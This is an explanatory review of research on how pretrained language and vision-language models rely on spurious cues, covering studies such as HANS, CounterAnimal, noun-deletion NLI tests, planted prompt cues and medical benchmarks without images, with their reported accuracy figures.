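Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied how pretraining helps language models against a known shortcut in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where the words two sentences share can mislead a model. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora, and tested them on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

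| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller version | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to exceptions in the fine-tuning data, MultiNLI. In 727 of its roughly 393,000 pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. Pretrained models could apparently generalize from these few examples.

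To check, the researchers removed the non-entailed pairs whose sentences shared the most words. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS, like the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. So pretraining had not given these models an understanding of grammar that could overcome the shortcut without counterexamples.

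The pattern of HANS scores also supports this. About 85% of the 727 exceptions involve rearranged words, the first of the three traps in HANS. The smaller RoBERTa scored 88.5% on that part of the test, compared with 70.0% and 63.9% on the other two.

The Quora data also contain exceptions, but models need more of them to learn the subtler distinctions in PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. Even a few exceptions can matter, though. A version of BERT trained on several related tasks at once scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data lowered this to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%.

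Exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues did not explain why the pretrained models did not simply memorise the exceptions.

### What pretraining can and cannot change

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry give a mathematical reason to expect this limit. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to tell cats from dogs, using daylight photos in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model might later be given photos taken at night, which are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Or it might be given mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs, which were present in the fine-tuning data but rare. They argue that pretraining can help with the night photos but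 not with the changed proportions.

Their proof concerns a linear model with logistic loss. Training changes a weight only through examples in which its feature is not zero. If a feature for darkness is zero in every fine-tuning photo, its weight keeps the value that pretraining gave it. The weights on shape and setting, by contrast, end up wherever the loss is smallest, whatever their starting values. In general, the final weights are

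ŵ = w\* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to the fine-tuning data)

where w₀ is the pretrained weights and w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The result assumes that the loss has a minimum, so it does not cover data that the model can classify perfectly.

Experiments with image networks gave similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet photos so that the colour matched the label during fine-tuning but not at test time. Two pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, had almost no effective robustness to this change, but much more when the tint appeared only at test time or when the test photos were upside down. On new photos that closely resemble ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models was more than 1.8 points above the line, although the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images.

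This seems to conflict with the gains on HANS, since MultiNLI contains a few examples of the relevant kind. Part of the explanation may be that effective robustness excludes gains that go with higher accuracy on familiar data, and pretraining raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by almost 17 points. Unlike the linear model, a deep network also learns features, so pretraining could make the core feature easier to learn from a few exceptions.

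Pretraining can therefore reduce the amount of good data a developer needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 64 portraits, chosen so that hair colour was not correlated with gender. The resulting model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA.

### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

A developer can adapt a pretrained network by training all its weights, which is full fine-tuning, or by training only the last layer, which is called linear probing. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two and also tried linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. They averaged accuracy over six familiar datasets and ten unfamiliar ones:

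| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on familiar data but seven points lower on unfamiliar data. The gap was largest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings, which scored 55.5% after full fine-tuning and 79.7% after linear probing. However, full fine-tuning did better on the two unfamiliar datasets that most resembled the training data.

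A small example shows how the loss can arise. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, h = x₁ + x₂. The model's answer is vh, where v is a new final weight that starts at zero. x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature. With very small steps, v rises to only 0.79, while the weight on x₁ inside the feature rises from 1 to 1.27. Since 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1, the model fits every training example and learning stops. The weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was zero in every training example. The model now computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, so its answers are too small whenever x₂ is positive and x₁ is zero.

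Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features for familiar inputs but not in other directions, so the last layer no longer suits both sets of features. Linear probing before fine-tuning avoids the problem in this example, because v then starts at 1 and there is no error left to correct. They proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks.

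In a real network the effect was less clear-cut. Full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal photos by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167, a much smaller difference than in the example. Doing linear probing first cut both figures to about 0.001, which supports the practical advice better than it supports the exact mechanism. Distortion also cannot explain what happened to CLIP on ImageNet, because Radford and colleagues left its features unchanged and trained only a classifier on top, which can lose robustness just by giving weight to the wrong features.

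### Shortcuts from the pretraining data

Zero-shot tests can reveal shortcuts that a model learned in pretraining, because the model has not been fine-tuned. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset, but only 70.1% of those on land backgrounds. CLIP had never trained on that dataset, so it must have learned to associate waterbirds with water from captioned photos on the web.

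Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from wildlife photos of 45 kinds of animal, each on a common background and on a rarer one. Every CLIP model they tested did worse on the rarer backgrounds. One recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For one medium-sized network, raising the number of pretraining images from 400 million to two billion reduced the drop in accuracy only from 20.9 to 20.0 percentage points, while a carefully filtered collection of two billion reduced it to 14.4. Larger networks also had smaller drops.

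Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP did, but the comparison is unfair to CLIP because Wang, Lin and colleagues used a CLIP model's failures to choose the animals and backgrounds. Many earlier tests favored CLIP because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Some of the images in those tests may also have been in CLIP's training data.

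The two sets of photos also differ in more than background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for some CLIP models the drop stayed almost the same when a program separated the animal from its background. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP does worse on unusual photos, but the background probably explains less of the drop than CounterAnimal suggests.

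### Tests of vision-language models

Many newer vision-language models combine an image network with a large language model, so they can answer questions about a picture. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for shortcuts in such models by starting with the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the mistakes that a misleading cue could explain, such as judging that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in the sunshine.

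For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. Some of the results for 15 models are shown here:

| Model | Original photos | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
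| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original photos is low by design, because Yang and colleagues chose photos it had got wrong. The other three models' scores on the generated pictures are better evidence, because those models were not used to select the cases. However, the ordinary questions are not the same questions and may be easier for other reasons. The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, though the strict selection probably missed many shortcuts.

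Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on generated pictures for some of the cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not trained on, so counterexamples to one correlation may help with others. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. The most obvious answer is usually wrong in the generated pictures, so the model may partly have learned to avoid obvious answers.

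*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that spurious cues also made models more than ten times as likely to report an absent object. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much 30 models relied on a misleading word pasted onto a photo. Real handwritten stickers tended to mislead the same models that relied most on the pasted word, so the measurement predicted failures outside the original test.

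Vision-language models sometimes take the shortcut of ignoring the image. *Mirage* (Asadi and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models scored surprisingly well on image benchmarks, including medical ones, when they received no images. The models described the missing images in detail, and their scores fell markedly when the researchers told them to guess. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested eleven models on questions written to depend on the image, and all of them did worse on those questions.

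The clearest failures involve things that almost never vary in the training data. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count parts of familiar things. All five counted correctly in every unaltered picture. Average accuracy fell to 17% when the researchers added a leg to an animal or a stripe to a logo, or made similar changes to flags and board games. For mammals with five legs, it was 2.5%.

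About 76% of the models' answers were the number that would have been right for the normal version, so the models were not just bad at counting. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered it by two to six points. *CounterCount* (2026) attributes such errors to associations the language model learned in its own pretraining.

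Pretraining on broad data makes a model more robust to the extent that the data contains enough counterexamples to a spurious correlation for the model to learn from. So far there is little evidence that it helps where counterexamples are missing. The web has some photos of polar bears away from snow, for example, but hardly any of dogs with five legs. For most purposes this gap does no harm, because nearly every dog a model sees will have four legs. It matters when the user needs to detect the exception, as when a customs officer wants to know whether the shoes in a photo are counterfeit and the only sign is a fourth stripe.

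## Do large language models exploit cues in test questions and prompts?

Large language models often exploit cues in test questions and prompts. They can label many natural language inference (NLI) pairs correctly with every noun deleted, and they can answer some medical questions about images they haven't seen. But a model that uses a cue doesn't necessarily need it. For example, a model may choose "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "not", and still be able to work out the answer when there is no such word.

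### Answering questions with the nouns removed

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured how much accuracy models retain when a question loses most of its content. They used a program to label the words in each NLI pair by part of speech, then deleted every word of one type from both sentences. Eight LLMs answered the altered questions without fine-tuning on the task. For comparison, they also tested older BERT-type models, such as RoBERTa, that had trained on intact NLI examples.

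Suppose the premise is "The museum is open every day" and the hypothesis is "The museum is not open on Mondays". Without nouns, they become "The is open every" and "The is not open on". A person would mostly have to guess how the two are related, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would still correctly label the pair a contradiction.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

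R = 100 × (s₂ − c) / (s₁ − c)

Here s₁ is accuracy on the intact questions, s₂ is accuracy on the damaged ones, and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three possible answers. R is 100 if the damage makes no difference and 0 if accuracy falls to chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI (MNLI) with nouns and 72.8% without them, so R is 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72.

They compared MNLI with ANLI, a 2020 dataset that has fewer easy cues because its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models of the time.

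| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, share kept without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
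| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast. The four LLMs with downloadable weights kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and no more than 27% on any of ANLI's three rounds.

Model size made little difference to how much accuracy the models kept on MNLI questions with the nouns removed. The two OLMo 3 models were trained on the same data, and the larger one, with 32 billion weights, was ten points more accurate on intact ANLI questions. On MNLI questions without nouns, it kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 68% for the model with 7 billion weights.

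Missing cues may not be the only reason the models did so much worse on ANLI. Deleting numbers reduced the four downloadable LLMs' above-chance accuracy by 2% to 4% on MNLI, but by 29% to 35% on ANLI. So ANLI's questions depend more on specific facts, such as dates and quantities, and the names in them may matter more too.

### Damaged questions push models towards one answer

When nouns were removed from the MNLI questions, Muse Glimmer 30B gave its most common answer 96% of the time, up from 63% with the questions intact. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share rose from 52% to 87%. A model that answers "neutral" almost every time will score close to chance even if it still has some information about the right answer.

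Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this without using the right answers. They averaged the model's score for each possible answer over all the damaged questions, subtracted that average from the answer's score on each question, and took the answer with the highest result. In an invented example, the averages are 0.2 for "entailment", 0.7 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "contradiction", and the scores on one question are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. The model's answer is "neutral", but subtracting the averages gives 0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, so the corrected answer is "entailment".

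The correction changed some results substantially. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after the correction. A researcher who looked only at raw accuracy would have greatly overestimated how much information the model had lost.

The figures for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are uncorrected because neither supplied answer scores. This matters for Grok 4.7, the only system that kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. For Qwen3.8-27B, the correction reduced the loss on MNLI from 25.9 to 20.4 points but left the loss on the first round of ANLI almost unchanged. If Grok 4.7 behaves in the same way, corrected scores would show a wider gap between the datasets. Grok 4.7 also answered only 400 questions per task, so the margin of error on its MNLI accuracy without nouns is about five points, or about 13 points of R. Its result is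 therefore weak evidence that reasoning removes the difference between MNLI and ANLI.

### Have the models memorised the questions?

One explanation is contamination. MNLI has been public since 2018, so LLMs may have seen its questions during training and might recognise them even with the nouns removed. The alternative is that the questions still contain usable cues without their nouns.

OLMo's developers publish their training text, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for runs of 13 words from each question. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of the questions in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of those in MNLI. The models with more exposure to ANLI's source text still did worse on ANLI. They found long hypotheses only 1% to 4% of the time, which suggests that the training text included the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI but few of its questions.

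Questions with familiar premises were also no more robust than the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to do so by chance. The search would have missed reworded copies, and it covered the training text for OLMo 2 because no index for OLMo 3 was available.

To test the other explanation, the researchers trained a hypothesis-only classifier like the one Gururangan and colleagues built in 2018, and it again got just over half of MNLI right. If the LLMs were using cues in the hypothesis, deleting words should lower their accuracy less on the questions this classifier got right. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on those questions than on the others when the nouns were missing, and 18.1 points less when the whole premise was missing. When only nouns and verbs remained, its accuracy fell more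 on those questions than on the others, because this deletion also removed "not", "never" and "no". Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo 3 model showed the same pattern.

The other five LLMs did not show it consistently on MNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on the questions that the classifier could answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they can't rule out that models with secret training data memorised MNLI.

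Their best evidence comes from 368 new NLI pairs, with premises taken from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses, in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended answer.

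No model could have memorised these questions, but when nouns were removed, all eight LLMs kept more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. The gap without nouns varied a good deal between models. Qwen3.8-27B kept 72% on the MNLI-style pairs and 47% on the cue-free ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 53% and 49%.

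This is good evidence that cues make damaged questions easier. It also suggests that cues explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI, because the models that answer directly kept much more of their performance on the cue-free pairs than on ANLI. Some less familiar cues may have survived in those pairs, or ANLI may be hard without nouns for other reasons. The two styles differ in more than cues, since the cue-free hypotheses are also longer. Most pairs had only one human label.

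The new questions rule out memorization of particular test items, but not every effect of contamination. MNLI's training examples are also public, so a model could have learned the dataset's cues from them and applied those cues to sentences it had never seen.

A model can also answer a damaged question correctly without using a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the LLMs on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with supporting passages. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a simple classifier found no useful cues in the questions' wording. The models had probably learned the answers in training. Recalling them isn't a harmful shortcut, but it makes BioASQ a poor test of how well the models read the passages.

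Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to this kind of damage reveals more about the benchmark than about the model. The contrast between MNLI and ANLI supports this conclusion, since it appeared in RoBERTa and in seven very different LLMs. But the model matters too, because the four downloadable LLMs kept anywhere from 47% to 70% when scored the same way on the same MNLI questions.

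### Cues planted in the examples

A prompt can introduce its own cues. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in such examples and tested whether models followed them.

In one experiment, a model had to label film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contained four labelled reviews, and the researchers added a neutral sentence, "This is a shortcut.", to the end of those with one label. They then added the same sentence to new reviews with the other label. A model that relied on this cue instead of judging the review itself would give the wrong answer.

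OPT-13B, which Meta released in 2022, scored 96.0% with ordinary prompts and 62.3% on this test. GPT-2 Large fell from 63.3% to 15.2%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. The extra sentence did little harm when it appeared in the examples but not in the new reviews, changing accuracy by less than five points in all but one of the cases Tang and colleagues tested.

The models picked up the cue even when only one of a prompt's eight examples contained the planted sentence, which was enough to cause a large drop. Writing styles, including imitation Shakespeare, also worked as cues, and a style cue could more easily arise by accident. For example, if a company's sample complaints all came from one formal writer, a model might learn to treat formal writing as a complaint.

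Tang and colleagues also report that larger models relied more on the planted cues, but their results are mixed. On two sets of film reviews, the largest OPT model lost the most accuracy when the cue was a sentence, but on product reviews it lost the least. When models had to extract a director's name from a text and the cue was a word, the loss fell from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest.

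It is also debatable whether following the planted cue is a mistake. If every positive example ends with "This is a shortcut." and no negative example does, both that sentence and the reviewer's opinion predict the label, and the prompt does not establish which one to use. A person would ignore the sentence because they know that a film review is meant to give an opinion of the film.

### Six shortcuts in one test

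Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a broader test called Shortcut Suite. Instead of planting cues in the examples, they put misleading cues in the NLI questions themselves. Three of the six cues come from HANS, in which the hypothesis reuses the words of its premise. The other three are changes to ordinary MNLI questions:

- **Negation.** The hypothesis ends with an irrelevant truth that contains a negation word, such as "and green is not red".
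- **Position.** A phrase such as "and red is red" appears five times before or after one of the sentences.
- **Style.** A program rewrites the premise in the manner of the Bible.

None of these changes should affect the right answer. The table shows accuracy without any examples in the prompt. The HANS rows cover only pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
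|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6% | 76.2% | 57.7% |
| HANS: same words | 100.0% | 97.7% | 40.7% |
| HANS: unbroken run of words | 73.5% | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| HANS: complete clause | 80.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 52.4% |
| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

GPT-4 made no mistakes on the first type of HANS pair, which fine-tuned BERT models usually get wrong. HANS had been public for years by then, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data. The negation phrases lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points and made it answer "contradiction" more often, which is consistent with an association between negation and contradiction. The strangeness of the sentences probably contributed too, since "and red is red", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by 18 points.

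Some of the lowest scores may reflect a general preference for one answer rather than the shortcut. Llama 2 13B got 0.8% of the non-entailed clause pairs right and 95.9% of the entailed ones, but it also favoured "entailment" on ordinary questions, where the three answers were equally common.

Prompt examples could lower accuracy even when nobody had planted a cue in them. Adding three randomly chosen MNLI questions to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the first type of HANS pair from 83.8% to 38.7%. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on the clause pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on the unbroken runs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

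The wording of the answers can also matter. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 32 HANS examples and asked for a "yes" or "no". It scored 26.7 points higher on entailed pairs than on the others. When the answers were meaningless codes such as "A4" and "B6", the gap fell to one point and overall accuracy was slightly higher. ChatGPT may have associated shared words with "yes" in particular, although the codes also forced it to learn the task from the examples.

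GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so these scores are no guide to how well a current model would do. However, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models still repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question was negated. For instance, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The cue here is the familiar link between Spain and Madrid, and the model ignores the "not" instead of giving it too much weight.

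### Medical questions without the image

Cues matter in practice when people use test scores to judge whether a model is ready for medical work. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Many of these questions include a written description of the patient, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without the image.

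The researchers therefore selected 175 questions from the first journal that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. They also changed the options, with these results for GPT-5:

| Options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

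Without the image, GPT-5 scored much better than chance, but this advantage disappeared when the original wrong options were replaced. It had apparently used those options to infer the likely answer, or it remembered some of the questions. With the image, replacing the wrong options made the questions easier. GPT-5 could therefore use cues in the options when it lacked the image, but its score with the image did not depend on them.

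The effect of reordering is less certain. The 5.7-point fall without the image amounts to only ten questions. Gu and colleagues treat the fall as evidence of a shortcut but say the 4.6-point rise with the image may be random variation. The fall is somewhat more convincing because every model they tested showed it.

In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image in each of 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as brittle reliance on familiar pairs of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 also could hardly have chosen the new answer half the time if it had ignored the image.

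Changing only the correct option can also mislead a model. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 multiple-choice medical questions. Accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points for the most robust of six models and by 38.2 for the least robust. Some of the fall may be unrelated to cues, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option, while the original questions only required recognising a good one.

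*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller changes, which allow a more precise test. In many multiple-choice questions the right answer is the longest, because the question writer adds details to make it strictly correct. GPT-5.4 edited wrong options in 306 medical questions so that length no longer indicated the answer, leaving the image, question and right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model configurations. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options less often, so the drop does not just reflect general confusion. Some edits may have made a wrong option more plausible as well as longer, which would exaggerate the effect.

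### Being misled by a cue without needing it

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model and, on average, beat radiologists by more than 10%. This shows that cues in the text are enough for a high score, but not that the other models ignored the X-rays they received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether it used an image.

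Removing the cue is a better test of whether a model depends on it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as answering correctly with a hint in the prompt and incorrectly without it. Because a model may change its answer by chance, Wang and colleagues ran each version of their length questions 20 times. Their 6.6-point average suggests that the models depended on the length cue for about 7% of those questions, though nearly all the questions contained it.

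By the same standard, current models hardly need MNLI's best-known cues. The eight LLMs scored 98% to 100% on the intact MNLI-style pairs among Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new questions, and 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free ones. The cues made a large difference only when the researchers removed the words that a person would use to answer.

However, a cue can mislead a model even when the model does not need it. OPT-13B classified 96% of film reviews correctly without the planted sentence, but still followed the sentence when it pointed to the wrong answer. Removing the cue would not have revealed this weakness, because accuracy would have stayed high. A test that reveals it needs a cue that contradicts the right answer, as in HANS and the tests by Tang and colleagues.

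*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives a possible explanation for such errors, which is that a shortcut in one part of the network overrides correct processing in another. The models in that study sometimes completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". But the word "cannot" made them favour "bird" less, so some part of the network was processing the negation correctly. Switching off certain attention modules, the components that pass information between words, largely restored the right preference.

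## Do large language models pick up spurious correlations from their own training text?

Large language models pick up spurious correlations from their training text. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where researchers planted a correlation and then broke it. Detecting such a correlation in an already trained model is harder, because a model that has memorised an answer can behave much like one that relies on a cue.

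### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

People writing about the same subject tend to use the same kinds of sentence. Recipes, for example, consist mostly of commands. A language model could therefore learn to recognise a subject from the grammar of a sentence without using the meaning of its words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this and whether it causes mistakes.

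In one example, a model correctly answered "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?". It also answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". Both questions consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle, so the model may have learned to associate that pattern with geography.

Shaib and colleagues treat a pattern as spuriously predictive when it is far more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, geography makes up 4% of the training text, and a pattern occurs in 20% of sentences about geography but only 1% of all sentences. Then 0.04 × 0.20 / 0.01, or 80%, of the sentences with that pattern are about geography. The pattern is therefore a good clue to the subject, but the model still answers "France" when someone uses the pattern to ask about the food in Paris.

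The answer to the nonsense question has another possible explanation. The model may have memorised that Paris and France go together, and might say "France" whatever the sentence. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change the meaning and the pattern independently. This is roughly what each explanation predicts about accuracy:

| What the model relies on | Usual pattern, meaning kept | Usual pattern, meaning broken | Pattern from another subject, meaning kept |
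|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the sentence | High | Low | High |
| A memorised pair, such as Paris and France | High | High | High |
| Particular words | High | Low | Low |
| The sentence pattern | High | High | Low |

### A planted correlation

Shaib and colleagues planted the correlation by fine-tuning three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For the country a place belongs to, the training sentence was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The researchers then tested the models with five wordings:

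- **Exact:** the training sentence.
- **Synonyms:** "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- **Antonyms:** "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with".
- **Nonsense:** "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- **Paraphrase:** a sentence with the original meaning but different grammar.

They also swapped the patterns between subject areas, for instance by using the pattern for a work's genre to ask about a place's country. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the swap, for the versions of OLMo 2 that can follow instructions:

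| Wording | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Swapping the patterns roughly halved accuracy on the exact wording, and the largest model lost the most. Larger models did better on paraphrases of a fact's usual sentence, but much of that advantage disappeared after the swap. The versions of OLMo 2 without instruction training gave similar results. Memorised pairs cannot explain the drop, because a model that had only memorised "Paris, France" would have done equally well with any pattern.

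However, the pattern alone was rarely enough, since the models got at most 24% of the nonsense sentences right even though these kept the usual pattern. The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of this experiment. The high scores with antonyms are also weaker evidence than they seem for Shaib and colleagues' view that grammar can override meaning, because two things that "lack a superficial detachment" are arguably still connected.

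The training sentences were also deliberately vague. A "fundamental association" could be with a country, a capital or a river, so only the form of the sentence showed which type of fact the researchers wanted. In one test, a model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the training data had used that sentence form for facts about what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province", which is also a sensible completion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn to link sentence patterns with subjects, but weak evidence that they would ignore a clear question such as "Which country is Catalonia in?"

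### Testing models that are already trained

For finished models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection that turns older datasets into instructions with a fixed set of sentence templates. OLMo 2 had trained on it. They tried every template on each example. If a template led the model to the right answer, they counted it as familiar for that example, and if not, as unfamiliar. They then replaced words in both kinds of template with synonyms:

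| Model | Mood of a tweet: familiar → unfamiliar | NLI: familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

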